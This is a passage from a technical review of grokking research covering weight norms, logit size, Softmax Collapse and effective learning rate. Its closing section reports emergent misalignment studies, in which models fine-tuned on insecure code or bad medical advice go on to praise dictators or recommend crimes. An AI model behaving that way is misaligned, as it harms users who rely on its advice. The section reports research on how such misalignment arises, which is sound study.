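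A scratchpad, in which the network writes out intermediate results, makes parity easy. For the string 1101, it can write 1, 0, 0, 1, where each entry is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the current symbol, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the string's length. With a scratchpad, the minima stayed flat even at a length of about 300.

The theorems apply to encoders, where every position can attend to the whole string, and they describe the shape of the loss, not the path training takes. Li and Cotterell's networks, in which positions attend only to earlier symbols, also failed to learn parity, so the difficulty may extend beyond encoders.

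Sensitivity has explained failures on other tasks less well. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studied a task in which several paths leave one starting point and a model must write out the one that ends at a given target. Models trained in the standard way only guess which path to take. Frydenlund had earlier conjectured that the task is hard because the answer depends so much on the single token naming the target, but the new experiments gave this explanation little support.

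Hiding some of the correct earlier tokens during training made small versions of the task learnable. Frydenlund argues that models otherwise learn to look up each step from the one before, so they never practise tracing a path back from its end. This result is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theorems, because those concern functions that depend on a large share of the input, and most of the paths in this task don't affect the answer.

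## Grokking under weight decay: how the norm sets the delay

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues named it in 2022, after training small transformers on arithmetic puzzles. The standard puzzle is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input contains no information that 60 comes after 59.

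Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small multilayer perceptron, a network without attention, on 1,882 of these questions and tested it on the other 7,527. By step 1,000 it answered every training question correctly but only about 20% of the test questions. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps, then jumped, passing 99% at step 33,000. The delay varied widely with the random seed. Three other seeds had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fourth still hadn't generalised after 400,000.

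A network can answer its training questions by memorising the answers, but this doesn't help with new ones. Networks that have grokked represent numbers as vectors arranged around circles, so they can add two numbers by adding two angles, much as on a clock. In a transformer that Manir and Rupa trained, five of these circular patterns accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number vectors, compared with about 75% in the perceptrons.

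### A range of norms that generalises

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that the late jump happens when the weights have shrunk to the right size. They trained networks with the norm held at different fixed values and plotted the training and test losses against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero beyond a certain point. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near a critical norm w_c. A network with a norm well above w_c can therefore fit its training data and still fail on new data.

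Once such a network has fitted its data, the gradient almost vanishes and only weight decay keeps moving the weights. If weight decay removes a fraction γ of the norm per unit of time, a norm that starts at w₀ reaches w_c after a time of

ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Liu and colleagues tested this by training one small network to imitate another, starting from weights twice the usual size. The imitating network generalised only with weight decay, and the time this took was inversely proportional to the decay strength. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed the same.

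They also produced grokking on ordinary tasks, though with less dramatic jumps. For handwritten digits, they used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they made the initial weights six times as large. Modular addition shows grokking without these changes, because memorising the answers raises the norm. When they held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay on arithmetic almost disappeared.

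### Why the general solution needs less norm

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why the solution with the smaller norm should generalise. It describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits with less norm, so weight decay favours it.

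Suppose each circuit has two weights in successive layers. The memorising circuit adds w₁w₂ to the correct logit and the generalising circuit adds 4v₁v₂. To produce a logit of 8 on its own, the memorising circuit needs two weights of 2.83, with a squared norm of 16, while the generalising circuit needs two weights of 1.41, with a squared norm of 4.

Now suppose that each circuit supplies half the logit, so the memorising weights are both 2 and the generalising weights are both 1. If weight decay shrinks every weight by 1%, each circuit loses about 2% of its output and the logit falls to 7.84. Gradient descent then raises each weight in proportion to its effect on the logit, which is 2 for a memorising weight and 4 for a generalising one. This brings the logit back to 8, with the generalising circuit gaining 0.128 and the memorising circuit 0.032. The cycle has moved 0.048 of the logit from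 the memorising circuit to the generalising one, and repeating it eventually moves nearly all of the memorising circuit's share.

The training loss hardly changes while this happens. On a new question, the memorising circuit produces arbitrary logits, so the network answers correctly only once the generalising circuit outweighs them. This could explain why accuracy jumps. Unlike the generalising circuit, the memorising circuit also needs more weight for every extra example, which fits Manir and Rupa's observation that the delay disappears when the network trains on a larger share of the questions. The delay occurs only if the memorising circuit forms first.

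### How long the shrinking takes

A model with three weights can show the same slow drift. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) trains one to add three numbers, using a single example that requires w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. The correct rule has weights (1, 1, 1), which is also the solution with the smallest norm. Suppose training first reaches (4, 1, −2), which also fits the example. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero and the loss restores their sum, so the weights' distances from 1 shrink by a fraction ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, these distances halve about every 690 steps.

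Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that this happens much more generally when weight decay is very weak. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay, until it reaches a set of solutions. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The theorem requires that the weights stay bounded without weight decay, which rules out classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, such as modular addition with the usual cross-entropy loss. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a smaller norm improves performance on new data.

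Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a formula for the number of steps between memorising and generalising:

delay ∝ 1/(ηλ) · log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²)

Here θ_mem is the network's parameters once it has memorised its data, and θ_post is its parameters after grokking. The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear near its solutions and that it generalises once its norm has fallen far enough. It therefore predicts how long the norm takes to fall, but does not explain why a lower norm leads to generalisation.

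They compared the formula with 293 training runs. Of these, 278 used a one-layer transformer on modular addition or multiplication. The table shows some averages for addition with η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

| Modulus | Squared norm after memorising | Squared norm after grokking | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
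| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

The formula gets the order and rough size of the delays right, but the measured delay varies about twice as much as the predicted one. The rate used for the predictions is also questionable. They match a shrinkage of 0.002 per step, the rate at which weight decay alone shrinks a squared norm (2ηλ), although the paper reports using the rate fitted to the actual norms, about 0.0014. At the fitted rate, the predicted delay for modulus 97 would be over 1,800 steps, nearly twice the measured one. Truong and colleagues also conclude that AdamW shrinks the norm faster than weight decay alone, but they compare the fitted rate with ηλ. The fitted rate is lower than 2ηλ, as one would expect if the loss gradient counteracts some of the decay.

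The delay follows the formula only loosely. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 made grokking about six times as fast, and lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 made it take 57 times as long, where the formula predicts a factor of ten for each. With λ at 0.01 or below, no network grokked within 15,000 steps, but 1/(ηλ) is then at least 100,000 steps, so those runs were too short to show whether any would. With λ at 5, weight decay was too strong for any network to grok.

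The remaining 15 runs trained perceptrons to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 20 to 40. These networks learned the rule no later than they fitted the training data, and their norm was larger at the end than when they fitted the data. This is consistent with the formula, since the networks had no excess norm to lose.

### Is there a critical norm?

If a network generalises once its norm has fallen far enough, that threshold might be the same for different networks. Manir and Rupa found that the root mean square weight at grokking averaged 0.0219 across five networks of the same width, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Two perceptrons with different activation functions grokked at 0.0219 and 0.0225, although one took 180,000 steps and the other 26,000. Manir and Rupa concluded that the activation function affects how quickly a network reaches the threshold, but not the threshold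 itself.

The evidence is thin, with one seed per network. The faster perceptron also had twice the weight decay, and with equal weight decay it took 54,000 steps. The two transformers grokked at 0.0254 and 0.0160, which are too far apart to suggest a common threshold.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) measured this more carefully in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, using a two-layer perceptron trained on addition modulo 59. As they varied the share of questions used for training from 30% to 65%, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4, a variation of 1–2%. But it fell from about 63 at a weight decay of λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3, and it increased with the modulus.

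### Holding the norm fixed

The nearly constant norm at grokking might be required for generalising, or it might just be the norm the weights have reached by then. To find out which, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm at a chosen value once a network had memorised its data, by uniformly rescaling all its weights after every step. The table gives the median result of 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

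| Held norm, relative to free training | Held norm | Steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

Networks grokked at every norm tested, so none of these values is a threshold. What changes is the time they need, which follows

T ∝ e^(αρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which freely trained networks grok. The exponent α was about 7.5, so each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the delay. Four moduli from 41 to 71 gave similar exponents.

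Truong and colleagues report that grokking time grows about 19-fold with the norm over the full range in their table, from 0.85 to 1.30. An exponential fits well between 0.85 and 1.15, where the time grows 9-fold, but growth is slower than exponential at the top of the range.

The smaller figure is also more trustworthy. A follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026), repeated two of the runs with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. At a relative norm of 1.15 the results agreed. At 1.25 the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,000 steps, but the 64-bit networks still hadn't after 60,000. Rounding errors had triggered the transition in the 32-bit runs, and they may also have affected the runs at 1.30, so the slower growth there could be an artefact.

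Large weights change direction more slowly, which lowers the effective learning rate, but raising the relative norm from 0.85 to 1.15 slows this change by only about a quarter, far too little to explain a 9-fold increase in the delay. Raising the learning rate 8-fold at a relative norm of 1.00 shortened the delay only 3.2-fold.

The clamp also cancels weight decay, because it immediately undoes any uniform shrinkage of the weights. Presumably the loss then moves the network towards the general solution instead. At a fixed norm, the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so a lower loss, which is the same bias that margin maximisation describes. A shrinking norm therefore speeds up grokking in these networks but is not necessary for it.

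Weaker weight decay can bring a freely trained network to at least some of the slow, high-norm states that the clamp holds, although Truong and colleagues argue that no amount of weight decay would. Their network with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as a clamp at 1.15. They compared the clamped networks only with freely trained ones that had λ of 1 or more.

### Why a single rescaling does little

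Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm at grokking, and then let training continue freely. The median grokking time varied only 1.2-fold across that range. It varied 7.3-fold when they instead held the norm fixed at values across a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual norm.

Training removes the effect of a single rescaling. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone removes 63% of a weight in 1,000 steps, while these networks usually take about 4,000 steps to grok. Most of the norm added by scaling the weights up can therefore disappear well before grokking. Starting from unusually small weights also had little effect, because the norm moved back towards its usual level.

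To test whether the clamp's strong effect came from the norm or from the constant rescaling, Truong continued training from the same saved network in several ways. Grokking took another 7,200 steps with the norm clamped at its saved value, and 24,162 with the norm clamped 15% higher. Both networks were rescaled at every step, so the difference must come from the norm. Without a clamp, the norm fell and grokking took 4,225 steps.

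### The size of the logits

Larger weights also produce larger logits, so the clamp raises both. Truong separated them by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss, which makes the logits smaller without changing the weights.

In the perceptron with modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% lengthened the grokking delay from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. With the norm still raised, a temperature of 1.5 cut the delay to 4,700 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 cut it to 3,450. Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% for modulus 97. The time to memorise the data barely changed. So under cross-entropy, the norm seems to delay grokking mostly by making the logits large.

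A plausible reason is that large logits leave little loss on answers that are already right, so the gradient is small. But Adam compensates when all gradients shrink together, so this can't fully explain the exponential delay.

The result also depends on the loss function. With squared error, the training targets fix the size of the outputs, so the temperature can hardly change it. Under this loss, raising the norm by 15% made grokking take only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long, compared with 3.4 times under cross-entropy. Truong leaves open what causes the remaining delay.

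### What changes in transformers

Layer normalisation weakens the link between the norm and the delay because it cancels the scale of the matrices before it. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalisation and sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Holding that norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and clamping an earlier group of weights had a similar effect. Manir and Rupa's transformers also used LayerNorm, which may be why their total norms at grokking differed.

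Without LayerNorm, the attention model behaved like the perceptron but was more sensitive to the norm. The exponent was about 15, so a 10% larger norm made grokking take 4.7 times as long. Grokking took 718 steps at a relative norm of 0.85 and 73,966 at 1.15. The attention model may be more sensitive because it multiplies more matrices together. Raising every weight by 15% makes the output about 1.5 times as large after three matrices, as in the perceptron, and 2.3 times as large after six, the longest path through the attention model.

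The temperature experiment only partly transferred to a transformer without LayerNorm. A 15% higher norm delayed grokking from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced this to 3,462. But the logits at grokking were smaller in the slow run than in the fast one, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Truong attributes this to erratic logits in the transformer but does not estimate how much of the delay they explain.

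Most of the evidence for the delay law comes from transformers, in experiments that tracked the norm as it fell under different training settings. The experiments that held the norm fixed mostly used two-layer perceptrons, plus a few one-layer attention models. The effect was weakest in the attention model with LayerNorm, which is the closest match to current language models because nearly all of them normalise their activations.

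### Approaching the minimum-norm solution

Weight decay leads a network towards a solution with a small norm, but whether that solution generalises depends on the task and on how the norm is measured. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies this in linear regression by comparing models that almost fit the training data with the smallest-norm model that fits it exactly.

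Different norms favour different solutions. If the weights (3, 0) and (2, 2) both fit the data, the Euclidean norm favours (2, 2), because its squares sum to 8 rather than 9. The sum of absolute values favours (3, 0), because its total is 3 rather than 4. This second norm favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero.

Kur and colleagues constructed a family of norms for which a small change in one setting determines whether the model recovers the true weights or predicts no better than always answering zero, with negligible training error in both cases. They also proved that, in sufficiently sparse problems, going from an approximate to an exact fit improves generalisation more when the norm favours sparse solutions more strongly. With the ordinary norm, this step brings no such gain on noise-free data and makes predictions worse on noisy data.

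Although weight decay penalises the ordinary norm, in a network with several layers it can act as a sparsity penalty on what the network computes. In the two-circuit example, the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of at least 2z to produce a logit of z. Because the penalty grows in proportion to z rather than z², it is smallest for a given logit when the network uses only the more efficient circuit.

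The ordinary norm can also produce a delay in a linear model, as the three-weight example shows. Kur and colleagues attribute these delays to the slow decay of parts of the initial weights that don't affect the model's outputs on the training data. Their own theory concerns how much generalisation improves near an exact fit, and doesn't predict how many steps the improvement takes.

They tested transformers in only one experiment, on modular arithmetic with five seeds. They multiplied the network's output by different constants, which changes which kind of solution training favours. Smaller constants led to larger late improvements, in line with the theory. But nobody has worked out which norm a transformer's training effectively minimises, or in what sense modular addition is sparse for that norm, so the theory can't yet give numerical predictions for transformers.

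## Grokking while the weights keep growing

Networks can also grok without weight decay, while their norm rises. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network generalises because its norm has shrunk to the right size. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that weight decay helps mainly by limiting the logits, which otherwise grow until rounding errors stop the network from learning.

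Most of the experiments used arithmetic modulo 113, with 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The models were a perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 units and a one-layer transformer with four attention heads. Other experiments raised the training share to 60% or 70%, or replaced the arithmetic with the parity of a few bits hidden in a longer string or with 200 images of handwritten digits. Every training step used the whole training set, and weight decay was off except in experiments that tested it.

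### Lowering the loss without changing an answer

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss just by enlarging its logits. Prieto and colleagues use the term "naïve loss minimisation" for a change to the weights that multiplies all logits by the same number above 1, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In a homogeneous network, scaling up all the weights by the same factor does this. Their perceptron has three weight matrices, so if it had no biases, making every weight 10% larger would make the logits 33% larger. In networks that aren't homogeneous, scaling up only the last layer has the same effect.

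After the networks reached perfect training accuracy, their updates quickly aligned with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. In the transformer, the alignment was strongest in the embedding and output matrices. The alignment peaked at about 0.15 in Merrill and colleagues' small language models, which can't predict every next token correctly.

A step whose cosine similarity with the weights is 0.9 still has 44% of its length at right angles to them, so the network can keep learning new things. Margin theory predicts that this kind of training will slowly widen the margin, but the theory assumes exact arithmetic.

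### When the gradient rounds to zero

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If there is only one other logit and it is lower by m, softmax computes p as 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A 32-bit number holds 24 binary digits, so adding much less than 2^(−23), or about 0.00000012, to 1 gives exactly 1. Since e^(−16) is about 0.00000011, p rounds to 1 and the gradient becomes zero once the correct logit leads by about 16. The corresponding lead is about 7 for 16-bit numbers and 36 for 64-bit numbers.

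The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient for the correct logit are exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. The wrong logits are still pushed down very slightly, and Adam can magnify tiny gradients, but it cannot magnify a gradient that is exactly 0.

The weights don't have to grow much to reach that point. If the correct logits lead by 5, making every weight in a three-matrix network 50% larger raises the lead to about 17.

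When the perceptron was trained on 40% of the pairs, its test accuracy never rose above chance. With larger training sets it started to generalise without weight decay, then stopped as the gradients of many examples became zero. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed this and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit numbers made it happen sooner. Since only the precision changed, this is good evidence that rounding stopped the learning. However, 64-bit numbers were not enough to make the perceptron generalise from 40% of the pairs.

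In another test, Prieto and colleagues took a network that would have generalised and removed the gradient for the correct logits from step 6,000 onwards, and the network stopped improving. They say they did this by multiplying the correct logits by 0, which would also change the loss, so the result is harder to interpret than that of the change in precision.

Rounding can also help a network grok. In Truong's clamped perceptrons, about 31% of the training examples had collapsed at a relative norm of 1.25, where the 32-bit networks grokked and the 64-bit ones did not. Prieto and colleagues suggest, without testing it, how a collapse might help under Adam. Zero gradients shrink Adam's running average of squared gradients, so the next nonzero gradient can cause a huge step, which may throw the network out of the collapse.

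### Generalising without weight decay

StableMax, a replacement for softmax in the loss, grows much more slowly than an exponential. It turns each logit x into

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0

s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For logits of 8 and −8, the two softmax terms differ by a factor of about 9 million, while the StableMax terms are 9 and 1/9, a factor of 81. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller term disappears only when the logits reach about 2,900 and −2,900.

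With StableMax and no weight decay, the perceptron grokked addition from the same 40% of pairs on which it had failed with softmax. It also grokked other standard tasks, including hidden parity. The norm rose substantially while the networks generalised, so grokking does not require a falling norm. The output weights for addition concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of networks that grok with weight decay.

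StableMax also compresses the logits, as well as preventing rounding errors. It is equivalent to applying ordinary softmax to compressed logits, where a positive logit x becomes log(1 + x). Making a large logit 100 times as large adds only about 4.6 to its compressed value, so the weights can grow a great deal while the compressed logits stay small. The result therefore doesn't show whether rounding or the size of the logits was the main obstacle.

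Limiting the logits directly, by adding their norm to the loss, also produced grokking without weight decay. Dividing the logits by a fixed 100,000 only postponed the collapse, presumably because training could enlarge them again.

Prieto and colleagues also removed naïve loss minimisation itself, with a method called ⊥Grad. It subtracts from the gradient g the part that lies along the weights θ:

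g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) · θ

⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. For weights (3, 4) and gradient (5, 5), that part is (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). With this change to SGD, the transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, so the delay that defines grokking disappeared. On addition, the perceptron generalised sooner with ⊥Grad than with the best of several weight decay settings. The weight norm can't have fallen in the SGD runs, because a step at right angles to the weights always increases their norm.

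This suggests why weight decay works, and why it works slowly. Naïve loss minimisation pushes the weights outward, and weight decay pulls them back along the same line. At first, larger logits lower the loss by more than the larger norm adds to the weight decay penalty. Once the two effects balance, only the part of the gradient in other directions can reduce the sum of loss and penalty.

Neither method improved ordinary language modelling. After one pass through Wikitext-103, a small GPT-2 ranked the correct next token in its top five 60.5% of the time with standard training, 59.6% with ⊥Grad and 51.9% with StableMax. Larger logits do little to lower the loss of a model that is often wrong about the next token, so there was probably no runaway growth to prevent. ⊥Grad did raise accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 60.0% to 62.7%.

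### More networks with a rising norm

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, reports grokking outside the expected range of weight norms in classifiers trained on real data. According to Truong and colleagues, these included networks trained without weight decay on handwritten digits and film reviews, whose norms increased. Golechha proposes other signs that generalisation is approaching, such as the share of inactive units.

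Penalties on quantities other than the Euclidean norm can also cause grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, used penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions, and the Euclidean norm often grew while their networks generalised. This fits the regression results of Kur and colleagues, where the best norm to minimise depends on the task.

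Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it as a teacher, with its output probabilities helping to train a second transformer on arithmetic modulo 107. When the second network was trained on 20% of the input pairs without the teacher, it did not generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With the teacher it generalised quickly, and its norm rose throughout training when there was no weight decay. All these networks used StableMax.

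Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. Their results support this, but the teacher supplies information about the rule that ordinary training data lack. Without the teacher, when networks trained on 30% of the pairs, whether they grokked within 15,000 steps still depended on weight decay. Singh and colleagues also claim to have disproved the idea that the general solution is more efficient. But efficiency here means needing less norm to produce the same logits, and a network can use the more efficient circuit while its logits and norm grow.

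In other experiments, the falling norm does seem to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained on 200 images of digits with cross-entropy and weights 100 times the usual size, test accuracy stalled at 30–40% for a long time, then rose to about 75%. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes the late improvement in this kind of experiment entirely to the falling norm, but notes that other cases don't need one. When Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment, nearly all the training examples were in Softmax Collapse from the start. Accuracy improved once weight decay had shrunk the weights enough to end the collapse for some examples. So a falling norm can be essential when the weights start out very large, perhaps because it makes the gradients usable again.

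Boursier and colleagues' theory of slow norm reduction is compatible with both kinds of result, since it doesn't cover the unlimited norm growth that naïve loss minimisation causes. However, generalisation with a growing norm may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) tracks the norm without weight decay and describes networks that stop generalising long after they have grokked.

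### Equal norms, different delays

If the norm alone explained grokking, networks with the same norm should generalise at the same time. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. They trained a network until it generalised, found a sparse subnetwork that could do the task on its own, and reset its weights to their initial values. They then compared it with full networks whose initial weights they had scaled down to the same norm. The subnetwork generalised much faster, whether they matched the ordinary norm or the sum of absolute values.

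The choice of subnetwork already contains information about the solution, which the full networks had to learn. The norms also matched only at the start, and in Truong and colleagues' perceptrons, starting from unusually small weights had little effect on when the networks grokked. Still, the experiment shows that a good structure can save a lot of time at a given initial norm.

In a later experiment, described in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) matched the norm throughout training. They measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly a network's final internal vectors spread over the available directions. It is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the additions modulo 97, spectral entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average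 of 0.61 by the time the network grokked. The norm rose and then levelled off, and saved networks with nearly the same norm could have very different test accuracies.

To slow this concentration, the team mixed 10% of another example's vector into each vector during training. Grokking then took 19,420 steps on average, compared with 14,360 without mixing. When they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed its course in training without mixing, 28 of 30 runs grokked, taking 22,664 steps on average. A difference in norm therefore can't explain the delay.

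The experiment doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the falling entropy drives generalisation. Mixing in an unrelated vector reduces the variation in every direction by about the same proportion, so it doesn't directly change the entropy. But it adds noise to the vector the network uses to answer, which could delay learning by itself. In perceptrons, the entropy fell without any grokking, so low entropy isn't sufficient to cause it.

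Grokking time also depends on how the norm is divided among the layers. Truong held a perceptron's total norm fixed and moved part of it between the embedding and the output matrix. For addition modulo 59, the median grokking time ranged from 1,825 to 4,012 steps, although three of the twelve networks in the fastest group did not grok within the allotted time.

### The effective learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that grokking depends on how large the updates are relative to the weights. To generalise, a network that has memorised its data must replace the features it used for memorising, and small relative updates hardly change them. Weight decay would then help by keeping the effective learning rate high.

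They trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the additions modulo 117, for up to a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In some runs they let the norm change freely, and in others they regularly rescaled the weights to their initial norm. Without layer normalisation, the rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, whereas the others needed strong weight decay to do so. The norm therefore didn't have to fall below its initial value for the network to generalise. But without layer normalisation, rescaling the weights also limits the size of the logits, so Prieto and colleagues' account predicts the same result.

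With layer normalisation, the rescaled networks failed completely. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation making the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which made attention too sharp to train easily, while the rescaling prevented the query and key matrices from shrinking to compensate. The networks generalised again when they applied weight decay to layer normalisation's learned multipliers. A high effective learning rate is therefore not sufficient for generalisation.

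Their strongest evidence comes from changing the learning rate partway through training. They kept the norm roughly fixed and first trained at a rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then produced grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did not. Since the norm hardly changed, it can't have caused the grokking. However, the learned multipliers could still change, and this could change the size of the logits.

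Truong and colleagues reply that in their clamp experiments the norm affected grokking time far more than the learning rate did. But a higher norm also enlarges the logits, so this comparison doesn't separate the norm's effect from theirs. The StableMax results also limit the learning-rate account. Those networks grokked even though their norm rose at a constant learning rate, which lowers the effective learning rate. For grokking to occur, the effective learning rate may only have to stay above some minimum.

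### Separating norm, logits and learning rate

The norm can determine when grokking happens if it sets the scale of what the network computes, as in perceptrons and attention models without normalisation. The link may also be weaker in tasks where many solutions with different norms generalise. Truong and colleagues tentatively explain their weaker results on hidden parity this way. Across all these experiments, a falling norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking.

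In one kind of network, the norm provably has no effect of its own. Take a perceptron with three weight matrices, ReLU and no biases, trained by Adam without weight decay. Multiply all its initial weights by c, and make two adjustments:

- divide the logits by c³ before computing the loss
- multiply the learning rate by c

The loss is then the same as before, and each step turns the weights by the same angle. Apart from rounding and Adam's epsilon, the network with larger weights makes the same predictions as the original throughout training. Any effect of the overall norm must therefore come through the size of the logits or the effective learning rate.

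Truong's results suggest that the logits matter more than the norm. In a grid of four norms and three temperatures, the size of the logits after division by the temperature explained about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time, and adding the norm explained only another 1–2%. For example, networks with a relative norm of 1.00 and a temperature of 1.3 grokked after 2,125 steps, while those with a norm of 1.10 and a temperature of 1.7, whose logits were the same size after division, grokked after 2,475. However, Truong measured the logits at the moment of grokking, so their size is partly a result of the training it is meant to explain.

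If the norm is 15% higher, a temperature of 1.15³, or about 1.52, would compensate for the larger logits. With a temperature of 1.5, Truong's network still took 28% more steps than at the original norm. Its effective learning rate was 13% lower, but judging by how learning rate affected the earlier clamped networks, that would account for only about 8% more steps. The rest may come from the biases and the smoother activation function, which the exact argument doesn't cover. Repeating the experiment in 64-bit arithmetic with ReLU, no biases and a 15% higher learning rate would test this, since the extra delay should disappear if the explanation is right.

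Two further experiments would measure each effect separately. One would vary the learning rate at a fixed norm, adjusting the temperature at every step to keep the logits the same size. The other would vary the size of the logits with the ratio of learning rate to norm fixed, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues did when they matched loss curves in pretraining. Both should use 64-bit numbers to postpone Softmax Collapse.

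Lyle and colleagues' failed runs suggest that the norm can also act through attention in a transformer. The same experiments would then need a second temperature to hold the attention scores steady, or QK-norm without learned gains to limit them.

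## Fine-tuning: why the broad solution can cost less norm than the narrow one

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, starts to behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models' answers to unrelated questions then praised dictators or recommended crimes.

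A dataset of bad medical advice fits both the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine" and the general rule "give bad answers". In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that training favours the general rule because it lowers the loss further with a smaller change to the weights. This resembles the circuit efficiency that may explain grokking, except that the relevant norm is the size of the change made by fine-tuning.

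### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't isolate the narrow behaviour. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With one bad example for every twelve good ones, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

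Penalising changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine worked better. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as closely parallel ones in other fields, such as finance. During training, they used KL divergence to measure how much the fine-tuned model's token probabilities on this text differed from the original model's, and added the result to the loss. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

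Some models trained with a weaker penalty only looked narrow. They gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the general direction at too small a norm to affect their answers. The team therefore compared only narrow solutions that stayed narrow when scaled up.

They trained three kinds of addition to the model, each at layer 24 of 48. One was a steering vector, a single vector added to the model's internal vectors. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix W₀ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

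W = W₀ + ABᵀ

The rank is the number of columns in A and B, here 1 or 32. B starts at zero, so the norm of ABᵀ measures how much fine-tuning has changed the matrix.

### Comparing the two solutions

To compare the solutions at equal norm, Soligo and colleagues scaled each one's parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution typically had its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

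They then tested how well each solution withstood noise, by replacing its parameters x with

√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

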